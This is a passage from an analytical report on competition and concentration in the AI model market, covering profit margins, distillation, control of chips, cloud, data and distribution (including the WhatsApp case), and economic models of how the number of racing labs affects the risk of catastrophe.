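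An 85% margin could be a sign of market power or of a shortage, since Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and sellers can charge more when supplies are short. A lab also needs a wide margin on answers if its customers, rather than its investors, are to pay for the next model. OpenAI was far from that in 2025, when it reportedly spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

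### RAND's test

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, published by the research institute RAND in 2024, sets out a test for natural monopoly based on economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs, network effects, product homogeneity and social cost. The study predates DeepSeek's cheap models, so the test is worth repeating with evidence from 2026.

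Economies of scale and scope push a market towards natural monopoly, and so do sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves. A model that nobody wants has almost no resale value, and the contracts behind it are hard to escape. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and it can cancel few of its large computing contracts. A new firm that wants to match these commitments has to risk money it may never recover.

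Network effects give large chatbot firms little advantage. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as Facebook does. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet gains almost nothing when a neighbour signs up.

The evidence is mixed on product homogeneity, the degree to which buyers treat rival products as interchangeable. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general index of ability in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The two were nearly tied overall, but Astra was ahead in maths and behind in software engineering. Goldstein and Salib note that some people find one chatbot's personality less annoying than another's, and that many would happily pay for two. Differences like these let a firm survive even if its costs are higher than the leader's.

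Social cost is the damage a monopoly does through high prices, poor quality, limited availability or slow innovation. There is little sign of it so far, as prices are falling and models are improving very quickly. The OECD paper notes, however, that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more text per task, so a customer's total bill can rise even as the price per word falls. Overall, the model market has the costs of a natural monopoly, but so far its products are not uniform and there is little sign of harm to customers.

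### How followers catch up

Using Epoch AI's estimates, Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive single training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did. That puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A tenfold rise over about 40 months is a doubling every year, slower than the threefold yearly growth that Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024.

Total spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The price of one training run is therefore a poor guide to the barrier a newcomer faces. Most of that barrier is the cost of finding out what works, and a newcomer who can see what worked for others avoids much of that cost.

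Goldstein and Salib's argument rests entirely on developers who follow the leading ones. They say that open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) are published so that anyone can download and run them, consistently match what the most advanced models could do six months earlier. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4. Its training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's training method for about $5 million.

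They give two reasons why following is cheap. First, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would still cost about $59 million six months later, and about $16 million after the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3. Falling costs therefore explain much of DeepSeek's saving, but they help a follower only six months behind much less. The second reason matters more for that follower. Small gains in ability at the frontier take enormous increases in computing, so a lab that settles for a slightly less able model can spend far less.

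Followers can also learn from the leader through distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This saves much of the work of writing problems and checking solutions. The technique is common, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

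Sources disagree about how much the Chinese labs owe to distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. This matters for competition because, if distillation is the main reason, a leading lab could widen the gap by restricting access to its models or not releasing its best one. If it is a minor factor, the followers could probably keep up anyway.

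Firms whose models are nearly as capable as the leaders' still earn far less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The gap is partly due to their lower prices, but it also suggests that customers will pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead.

Big Tech companies are also selling cheap models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, scored Meta's Muse Ember 36 on its index, against 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

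These models from Meta and Amazon will hold down the price of ordinary work such as summaries and simple code. They do less to spread control over AI, because both companies were already among the largest in the industry. Both can also afford to earn very little from a model. Korinek and Vipra used this reasoning to explain Meta's earlier decision to give models away, since Meta makes its money from advertising.

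### Whether the market is tipping

The market is becoming more concentrated for the most capable models and less concentrated for the models behind them. No new company has joined the leading group since 2024, and joining it now would take many billions of dollars and people who mostly work for the leaders already. Yet none of the leaders is far ahead of the others. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to ideal, because the leaders earn enough to keep inventing and the followers soon compete those profits away. That view is reasonable about prices but less reassuring about safety, because having a cheap model from six months ago gives the public no say over the most capable one.

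The best evidence that the market had tipped would be a gap between the leader and everyone else that widened over several generations of models, or investors refusing to fund the second-placed lab's next model. A large market share would not prove it, since ChatGPT's early lead shrank so quickly. Margins could also be a sign. If Anthropic still keeps 85 cents of every dollar once chips are plentiful, a chip shortage will no longer explain its high margin.

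The most likely cause of tipping is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders would find this hard to spot because the leading lab would first pull ahead with models it had not yet released, while public rankings still showed a close race.

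## Control of chips, cloud, data and distribution

A lab that can afford to train a leading model still needs chips, data centres, training text and a way to reach people. Other companies own most of these, and some sell their own chatbots, which gives them a reason to hinder rivals. They have seldom shut a rival out completely. The clearest exception is Meta, which banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp in January 2026 and restored their free access in Europe only when the European Commission ordered it to. More often, owners of these inputs have kept selling to rivals and bought stakes in them.

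### When shutting out a rival pays

Economists call this kind of exclusion foreclosure. Akimitsu defines it as using control of a bottleneck input to deny rivals access. A company can do the same with a channel to customers, such as a phone's home screen or a messaging app.

Refusing to sell to a rival can lose a company more profit than it gains. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 billion a year in profit by renting computing to a rival lab, and the lab's customers are worth $6 billion a year in profit to whoever serves them. If the cloud company refuses to sell, the lab finds most of its computing elsewhere but loses a fifth of its customers, half of whom move to the cloud company's own chatbot. The cloud company gains $0.6 billion a year from those customers but loses the $2 billion from the lab, leaving it $1.4 billion a year worse off.

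Now suppose that nobody else can supply the lab. It loses all its customers, half of them move across, and the cloud company gains $3 billion. Refusing pays whenever

f × d × V > R

where f is the share of customers the rival loses, d is the share of those who come to the refuser, V is the yearly profit from all the rival's customers, and R is the profit the refuser gives up by not selling. A supplier with many competitors can't make f very large, so foreclosure is mainly a danger where rivals have nowhere else to go. It can also be partial. The owner can charge rivals more, deliver late or save the best terms for its own product.

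Vertical integration creates the motive to disadvantage rival chatbots, since a company that sold only computing would have no chatbot for their customers to switch to. Integration can also help customers. If one monopolist sells chips to another that sells chatbots, each adds its own profit margin and the public pays both. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a single firm owning both stages would charge less and sell more.

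### Chips

Akimitsu's August 2026 paper puts the layers of the AI supply chain on one scale, the HHI.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
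| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Some chips also need gallium, a metal from earlier in the supply chain. China produces about 99% of it, which gives an HHI of 9,804 if the country is counted as one firm.

In Akimitsu's reading, concentration rises as one moves upstream from the chatbot towards the raw materials, while regulators and journalists mostly watch the models. He adds that antitrust law can do little about the most concentrated layers because they are foreign-owned or state-controlled. An American court, for example, cannot create a competitor to ASML.

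The figures for packaging and lithography are hard to dispute, but the figure for models is much weaker. It comes from one day's traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Its users are probably unusually willing to switch. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic, which is very different from the consumer market outside China. Sensor Tower's count of chatbot users gives an HHI of 3,064, more than twice Akimitsu's figure for cloud computing. By that measure, concentration falls from chatbots to cloud computing, then rises steeply through the chip industry.

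Akimitsu's cloud figure uses revenue from cloud services of every kind as a stand-in for who has the computing power, which leaves out machines that companies buy for their own use. Meta, for example, planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of Big Tech. The HHI for ownership of AI computing could therefore be well above or below his figure of 1,410. He labels both the model and cloud figures as proxies. He also leaves out the squared shares of small firms that his sources report only as a group, so each index is a lower bound for the market it covers.

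Nvidia, the most important chip company for chatbots, isn't on his index. For AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, he gives only the leading company's share, which is Nvidia's at about 86%. That share alone would contribute nearly 7,400 points. Unlike ASML and TSMC, Nvidia is an American company, so US antitrust agencies could act against it if they found that it had broken the law.

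Akimitsu argues that a bottleneck far up the supply chain threatens the supply of AI more than its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price hardly matters to the buyer. But a factory that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

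So far, governments have used these bottlenecks more aggressively than companies have. ASML and TSMC have no chatbots to favour, and Nvidia does best when many labs bid for its chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese labs have kept training models that are months behind the leading American ones, so even these restrictions have slowed them more than excluded them.

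Within the United States, labs had trouble getting chips mostly because there weren't enough. In late 2023, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips on the major clouds. One said that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. In a shortage, sellers choose which customers to serve, which tends to put small newcomers at a disadvantage.

Nvidia's position also depends on software. Programmers write code for its chips with a platform called CUDA, which doesn't work on other companies' chips, so a lab that changes chips must rewrite part of its code. Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia because they design their own AI chips, but they offer those chips only through their own clouds. A lab that moves from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's then depends on Amazon for both chips and data centres.

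The bottleneck in chip packaging may have some benefit for safety. Akimitsu cites research that finds computing unusually easy to govern, because outsiders can detect and count the chips and suppliers can withhold them. A common rule on the speed of development would be much easier to enforce if one company packaged nearly all the advanced chips than if thirty did. But whoever controlled the bottleneck could also decide which labs could exist.

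### Cloud computing and the labs' investors

OpenAI and Anthropic grew by taking investment from cloud computing companies and spending much of it on computing from the same companies. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered five companies to answer questions about these deals. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The investments had reached the following amounts, according to the companies and the press.

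| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Cloud spending the lab promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff called the arrangement circular spending, and it protects the investor from much of the risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could rent the data centres to others or use them itself.

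The contracts gave the investors a good deal besides shares:

- At least one lab had to put new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it released them itself, and couldn't keep substantially better ones for its own direct customers.
- At least one cloud company could advise its partner and hear about important decisions in advance.
- The investors received some of the labs' technical secrets, along with customer and revenue figures. One of them described this as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for computing, in a document that the FTC staff quoted.
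- Some labs got discounts significantly larger than some of those the cloud companies advertised to the public.

The technical secrets are the most worrying for competition because all three investors build their own models. One company saw its partnership as a way to learn how to train leading models until its own were good enough. Executives at another agreed that it made no sense to spend money twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. That decision may have removed a potential competitor without anyone shutting it out.

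Leaving a partner is slow. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. FTC staff also raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit the computing it rents to labs other than its partner. They found no proof that any had done so deliberately, though a startup that can't get chips is in much the same position either way. They did find that a cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve "a growning number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing. They also found a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using up scarce chips.

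The FTC staff stressed that their report was not a legal or economic analysis of the market, and their documents ran only to September 2024. When the agency released the report, Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He became the agency's chairman within days. Seven months later, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

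The exclusive deals have loosened a lot. According to the AI Now Institute, by early 2025 OpenAI could buy computing from other companies, including Oracle, though Microsoft kept a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. When OpenAI reorganised as a more ordinary company in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of it and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

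A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 Nvidia and Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI too. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have therefore all backed both of the leading independent labs.

These overlapping stakes give a supplier less reason to withhold resources from either lab, because doing so would damage its own investment. They might also make the labs less eager to race, since an investor with shares in both gains less when one beats the other. This second effect is probably small. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes when FTC staff examined them, and nobody has shown that any investor asked a lab to slow down.

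Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 should eventually make early investors' shares easier to sell, but it did little to reduce the company's dependence on suppliers. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which is tiny compared with the purchase commitments it had made by the middle of 2026. A lab with commitments that large has to keep growing quickly, whoever owns its shares.

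Control of the cloud has apparently not kept out any of the leading labs. Anthropic has contracts for computing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which sell competing assistants. Smaller labs did go without computing in 2023, and some that might have become serious competitors probably gave up or sold themselves to a larger company. The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud companies profit either way, because scarce computing lets them charge more and cheap computing brings in more customers. The argument is right about their profits but weaker as a case that they decide who competes, because a supplier that profits from every lab has little reason to favor one.

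### Data

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. FTC staff calculated that this is about as much text as 112 million novels. Developers copy text from the web, pay for it, or use what people have posted on services the developers own. Most of the public web has already been used to train at least one model, so other text has become more valuable.

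Many publishers now tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away, and in July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking them by default for new customers. Some owners sell access instead. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and then to OpenAI in 2024, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic, accusing it of copying them without permission. The Reddit licences aren't exclusive, but a newcomer that can't afford one is in much the same position as if they were. Companies that copied web pages before these restrictions also still have that data.

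The owners of search engines and social networks have a further advantage because publishers can't easily refuse them. A newspaper loses little by blocking OpenAI's crawler, but if it blocks Google's search crawler, it disappears from Google's results. Google uses the same crawler for the AI answers at the top of those results.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating a similar problem with Meta. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA investigates Meta’s commercial terms*, Meta planned new terms that could have let it collect content from the websites of businesses that use its services and use that content in its own products, including AI. The businesses would have had no choice. Thousands of them depend on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers, so leaving would be expensive. Meta paused the change in late October 2026, before the investigation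 began, and the CMA hasn't decided whether the terms would break the law.

Chatbots also need fresh information. In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could give better answers about current events. Google refused, an OpenAI executive testified in the US search case the following year. OpenAI used other search providers, and ChatGPT's audience kept growing. The refusal may have made ChatGPT's answers worse, but it didn't shut ChatGPT out of the market.

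There's no good evidence that a lack of data has kept any lab from building a competitive model. Several Chinese labs and Anthropic have built one without owning a search engine or a social network. The FTC staff left open how much the big platforms' control of data has hurt other developers, and the answer could change as labs run out of public text. For now, labs fail much more often for lack of chips or money than for lack of data.

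### Distribution

Finally, a chatbot company needs a way to reach users. A default is the product someone gets without choosing, such as the search engine in a new phone's browser, and most people never change it. The AI Now Institute points to 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, but Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose. Investors seem to have concluded that if good models became cheap, the companies that already had customers would benefit most.

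**Google's defaults.** In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search and search advertising. In 2021 Google paid Apple, phone makers and others $26.3 billion, mostly to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that putting Gemini into search gave Google an "unbeatable advantage".

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people search.

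Although the court had not found that Google did anything illegal with Gemini, Mehta included it in the remedies so that Google couldn't repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. But he still let Google pay for default placement, as long as the deal wasn't exclusive, and later limited such contracts to one year. He was cautious partly because chatbots had become a threat to Google's search business. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the following month because it wanted stronger remedies.

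Google's defaults have probably taken some users from its rivals, but they haven't kept those rivals out or made Google unbeatable. Gemini has grown quickly since the end of 2024, but ChatGPT, which was preinstalled on almost no phones when it first became popular, still leads on most measures of use. Those measures leave out Google's AI answers in search, which reach people who never chose to use a chatbot.

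Apple controls the iPhone but has struggled to build a leading model, so it also uses other companies' models. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT if the user agrees. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple would base its next models on Gemini, including those for a more personal version of Siri. Apple said it would run them on its own devices and servers.

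Apple's Gemini deal is very different from Google's search deals because Apple is the buyer, and iPhone owners can still quickly download ChatGPT or Claude. But a place inside Siri is very valuable, and Apple can give it to whichever lab it likes. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that their earlier arrangement unfairly favoured ChatGPT. The Gemini deal weakens that complaint in one way, since Apple was evidently not tied to OpenAI permanently. It also means that Google, which already owns Android, now supplies part of the AI on iPhones.

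**Meta and WhatsApp.** WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and until January 2026 they could message several AI assistants there as if they were contacts. According to Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, these included Meta's own assistant, ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The assistants connected through a paid service that WhatsApp built for businesses.

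Meta had encouraged AI companies to build for WhatsApp and had given some of them technical help. On 15 October 2025 it changed the terms of its WhatsApp service for businesses to ban companies whose main product was an AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Other businesses, such as airlines, could still use AI to answer customers' questions, and Meta AI remained available on WhatsApp. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, Turkey's competition authority observed that Meta had also given its own assistant an icon that users there couldn't remove.

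The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might step in before the case was over. Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, but charged them a fee. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, and the Commission concluded that it amounted to the same ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and the Commission could fine Meta up to 10% of its yearly turnover for disobeying it.

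Meta had two decent arguments against opening WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots. A spokesperson said that WhatsApp isn't a key channel because people can get chatbots from app stores, websites and their phones' operating systems (AFP, *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*). Meta also complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In addition, it claimed that the assistants put technical pressure on WhatsApp. The Commission's full decision rejected the claims that rivals don't need WhatsApp and that their assistants put technical pressure on it, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

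Meta's point about app stores is strong for ChatGPT, which had a billion users without much help from WhatsApp, but much weaker for a company like Luzia, which few people would think to look for in an app store. Ribera's case was also about timing, since a ruling several years later won't bring back any users that small assistants lose while the market is still forming.

Under EU law, it also mattered that Meta had given rivals access to WhatsApp before withdrawing it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that when a dominant company refuses access for the first time, regulators generally have to show that rivals can't do without it. If the company withdraws access it had already given, regulators have less to prove. This is sensible in Meta's case, since other firms had built products that relied on the access it offered, but it also gives other platforms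 a reason never to let rivals in.

Meta said it would appeal, but ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp in July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026). This is the only case here in which a company used its control of a channel to shut rivals out entirely. The exclusion lasted several months and ended only after a regulator intervened.

The Commission moved unusually quickly, issuing the order less than eight months after Meta changed its terms, while the US search case took almost five years to get from lawsuit to remedies. It has used this emergency power only once before under its current rules. In July 2026 it also set binding requirements for how Google must let rival AI assistants work on Android, according to *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld. That decision could matter more than the one on WhatsApp, since most of Gemini's users are on Android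 and all of their phones could run a different assistant.

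## Why more rivals may mean faster and riskier development

None of the leading labs is far ahead of the others, and each can afford to keep going. Economists have built several models of firms in this position, and in three of them labs rush more and take less care as the number of rivals grows. In the most detailed one, danger rises most when a second lab joins the first, and much less when a fourth joins. All of these models rely on assumptions that nobody has been able to check against real labs, and the only experiment described here had just two players in each race.

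### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early and very simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

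The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, ε, multiplied by the chance that this team wins at all, which is 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

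s = µ / (e × n)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ and e both equal to 1, this is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Cutting a corner helps a team just as much in a crowded race, but the team is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness matters.

In this model, the number of teams matters only if cutting corners gives a large enough advantage. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race. When µ is at least e × n, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. If µ is 4 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is zero with four teams and 20% with five.

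The result also depends on what the teams know. When all teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Extra teams shrink that lead on average, so they always add danger. This version of the model predicts the least care when the top two teams are nearly tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in September 2026, based on their best models.

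If each team knows only its own capability, though, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. This happens only where the danger is already small. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With µ at 6, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%.

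### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

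They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative, but firms race anyway "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

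In an invented example, a firm is worth $10 billion today, and its rivals are racing, which creates a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the firm whether or not it joins them. If it stays out, it is worth $6 billion on average. Joining adds a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion prize, which a catastrophe would also wipe out, so the firm's average value rises to 60% of $12 billion, or $7.2 billion. It is therefore better off joining, even though it would be worth $10 billion if nobody raced. This may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on developing it. They may want a rule that also stops their rivals.

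The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, the risk of disaster falls because some of the extra money and computing can go to safety, but above it the risk rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in having fewer firms and supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of ordinary competition policy.

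Polborn (2025) had reached a rather different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, which models players who compete in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but extra players reduce the recklessness, and how far everyone goes depends only on the most reckless player. Competition creates the danger in both of Polborn's models, but a fifth firm makes things worse in the later model and better in this one.

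### Gan's hurdle for one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most quantitative model. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the labs choose how much goes to capability research.

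When a lab slows down, safety knowledge has more time to build up. In Gan's baseline, a year of build-up cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But the lab also spends longer running models that are already dangerous. Under his assumptions the first effect is larger, so a month's delay usually reduces the total danger. He calls this reduction the value of a month, V.

He measures danger as hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, and adds it up over the takeoff period. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A value of 8.3% a month means one more month would cut H by 0.083. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, the extra month would lower it by about two percentage points.

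A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab values a given profit 0.25% less for each month it has to wait.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps in winning commercial leadership. At his value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π (pi) is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs would be worth at the end. Each lab keeps a basic value B whoever wins, and the prize is worth 3B, so π is 3/(3 + N).

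The right-hand side is the threshold that a month's safety gain must exceed for a lab to wait. A lab that waits a month loses r through the delay and some of its chance at the prize. In return, it makes only its own research safer, and that research is one-third of the danger when there are three labs. A common rule would make all three safer for the same month's wait. Each lab therefore needs N times as much safety from a month to justify waiting alone. Economists call this an externality, because the lab doesn't account for the danger its speed creates for others.

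With two labs, π is 0.6, so the hurdle is 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0% a month. The same calculation gives 8.3% a month for three labs and 10.6% for four.

| Labs | From delay (Nr) | From the prize (κ(N − 1)π) | Hurdle, a month | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | none | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
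| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The top row also describes a single lab. If N is 1, the prize term drops out of the formula because there's no rival to beat, leaving a hurdle of r. A monopolist would therefore go as slowly as many labs under a common rule. By these figures, merging four labs into three cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, going from three to two cuts it by 22, and going from two to one cuts it by 47.

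Gan finds that, with three labs, the race for the prize adds more to the risk of catastrophe than the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on one another. Without a prize to race for, the probability of catastrophe would be 12% even if the labs still ignored that danger. If they kept the prize but took full account of the danger from their own research, it would be 33%. The two causes multiply each other, so removing either one greatly reduces the risk. The race for the prize explains 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second.

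### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumption. Gan took it, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capability research. The model therefore shows how the risk would change with more labs, fewer labs or a common rule if the 75% is right, but it can't establish that figure.

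If he starts from 25%, the pattern holds but is weaker. The hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% a month to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points compared with 69 before. The prize explains 44% of that gap on average, down from 65%, though its share depends on the order. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no value of κ gives a 50% research share, because impatience and the shared danger alone push the labs past it. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. Those surveys ask a broader question, but someone who agrees with them has little reason to put much weight on the table above.

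The common rule in the table is also close to a ban, since labs would spend 0.06% of their computing on capability research for nearly six years. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule gives a 47% chance of catastrophe, which isn't much better than two labs racing. A realistic agreement to slow down by a year might therefore do about as much as removing one of three labs.

Gan counts only the labs' own losses. If a catastrophe killed millions of people, his formula would include the lost profits but not the lost lives, so the public would probably want slower development than even the labs' common rule would produce. He also leaves out customers' gains from getting better AI sooner, which are a reason to go faster. The lost lives would surely matter more than those gains if the risk were as large as 75%, but the balance is less obvious at 1%.

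The table also assumes that three labs are exactly as dangerous as one moving at the same speed, since Gan divides the same total hazard among them. It may be more natural to assume that each new lab adds its own danger. Gan tries this too, fixing each lab's hazard at one-third of the original total. His formula then gives a hurdle of about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each lab slows down a little as more join, since each has a smaller chance at a prize that is now a smaller part of the whole. Total risk still rises with every lab added, at least up to five, the most he calculated.

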